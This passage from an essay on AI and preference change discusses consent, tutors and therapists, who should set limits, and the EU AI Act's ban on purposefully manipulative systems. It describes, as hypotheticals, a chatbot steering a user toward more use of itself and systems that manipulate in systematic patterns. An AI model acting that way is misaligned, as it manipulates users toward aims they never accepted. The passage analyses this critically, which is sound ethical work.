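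These examples are a good argument against a general ban, but they don't show that an AI system may do whatever a teacher or therapist does. A client usually chooses her therapist, knows what the sessions are for and can leave. She doesn't have to agree to every question in advance. Charlie, for example, might want to be less anxious and still defend his habit of avoiding people. If he has asked for help with his anxiety, a therapist can challenge the habit openly, because he has consented to the aim. A chatbot that gradually steered him towards more conversations with itself would be pursuing an aim he had never accepted.

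Consent doesn't explain every acceptable change in preferences, because children have to go to school whether they want to or not. Societies accept this partly because parents can see what schools teach and teachers are accountable to others. Kanwal and Tran's comparison with a human tutor would allow an educational AI system considerable influence. But a tutor works with a few pupils at a time, while a popular program could influence millions in the same way. Kanwal and Tran do say that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a program that keeps information about its pupils for years would have to meet higher standards than one that gives a single quiz.

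They also want a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what those people want. A tutor that followed this advice might introduce an undecided pupil to several subjects before encouraging her in one. Even this modest form of influence requires a judgement about which options are worth keeping open.

### Who may decide?

In ordinary cases, the person whose preferences might change has the strongest claim to decide whether the change is acceptable. She knows most about her own life and has to live with the result. But she may be a child or addicted, or the system may already have influenced the preferences she would use to decide. In those cases, someone else has to set the limits, at least for a time.

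Developers now make many of the decisions about which preference changes are acceptable, often without describing them that way. A company that earns more when its users' preferences change has a reason to set loose limits on its own influence, so it shouldn't be the only judge of those limits.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively what counts as good assistance. They mention methods that already let members of the public help write the principles for training a model. Such methods would give users a say before a system has influenced them, but a majority can be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some social norms are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests.

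Russell faced a similar objection, that most people may want something immoral. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, he replied that following people's preferences is still better than letting one programmer impose his ideals, and that AI systems will improve as people become more enlightened. This is reassuring only if those systems don't steer people's ideas too much.

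The law can set a minimum standard without settling what a good change would be. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that use "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the Act was still a draft, recommends interpreting "purposefully" to mean a systematic pattern in how a system pursues an objective, rather than an accident. Under that interpretation, a system could be purposefully manipulative even if its developers never planned it. Regulators would need access to the system to find such a pattern. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote that companies rarely let outside researchers look for manipulation because the findings might damage the companies' reputations.
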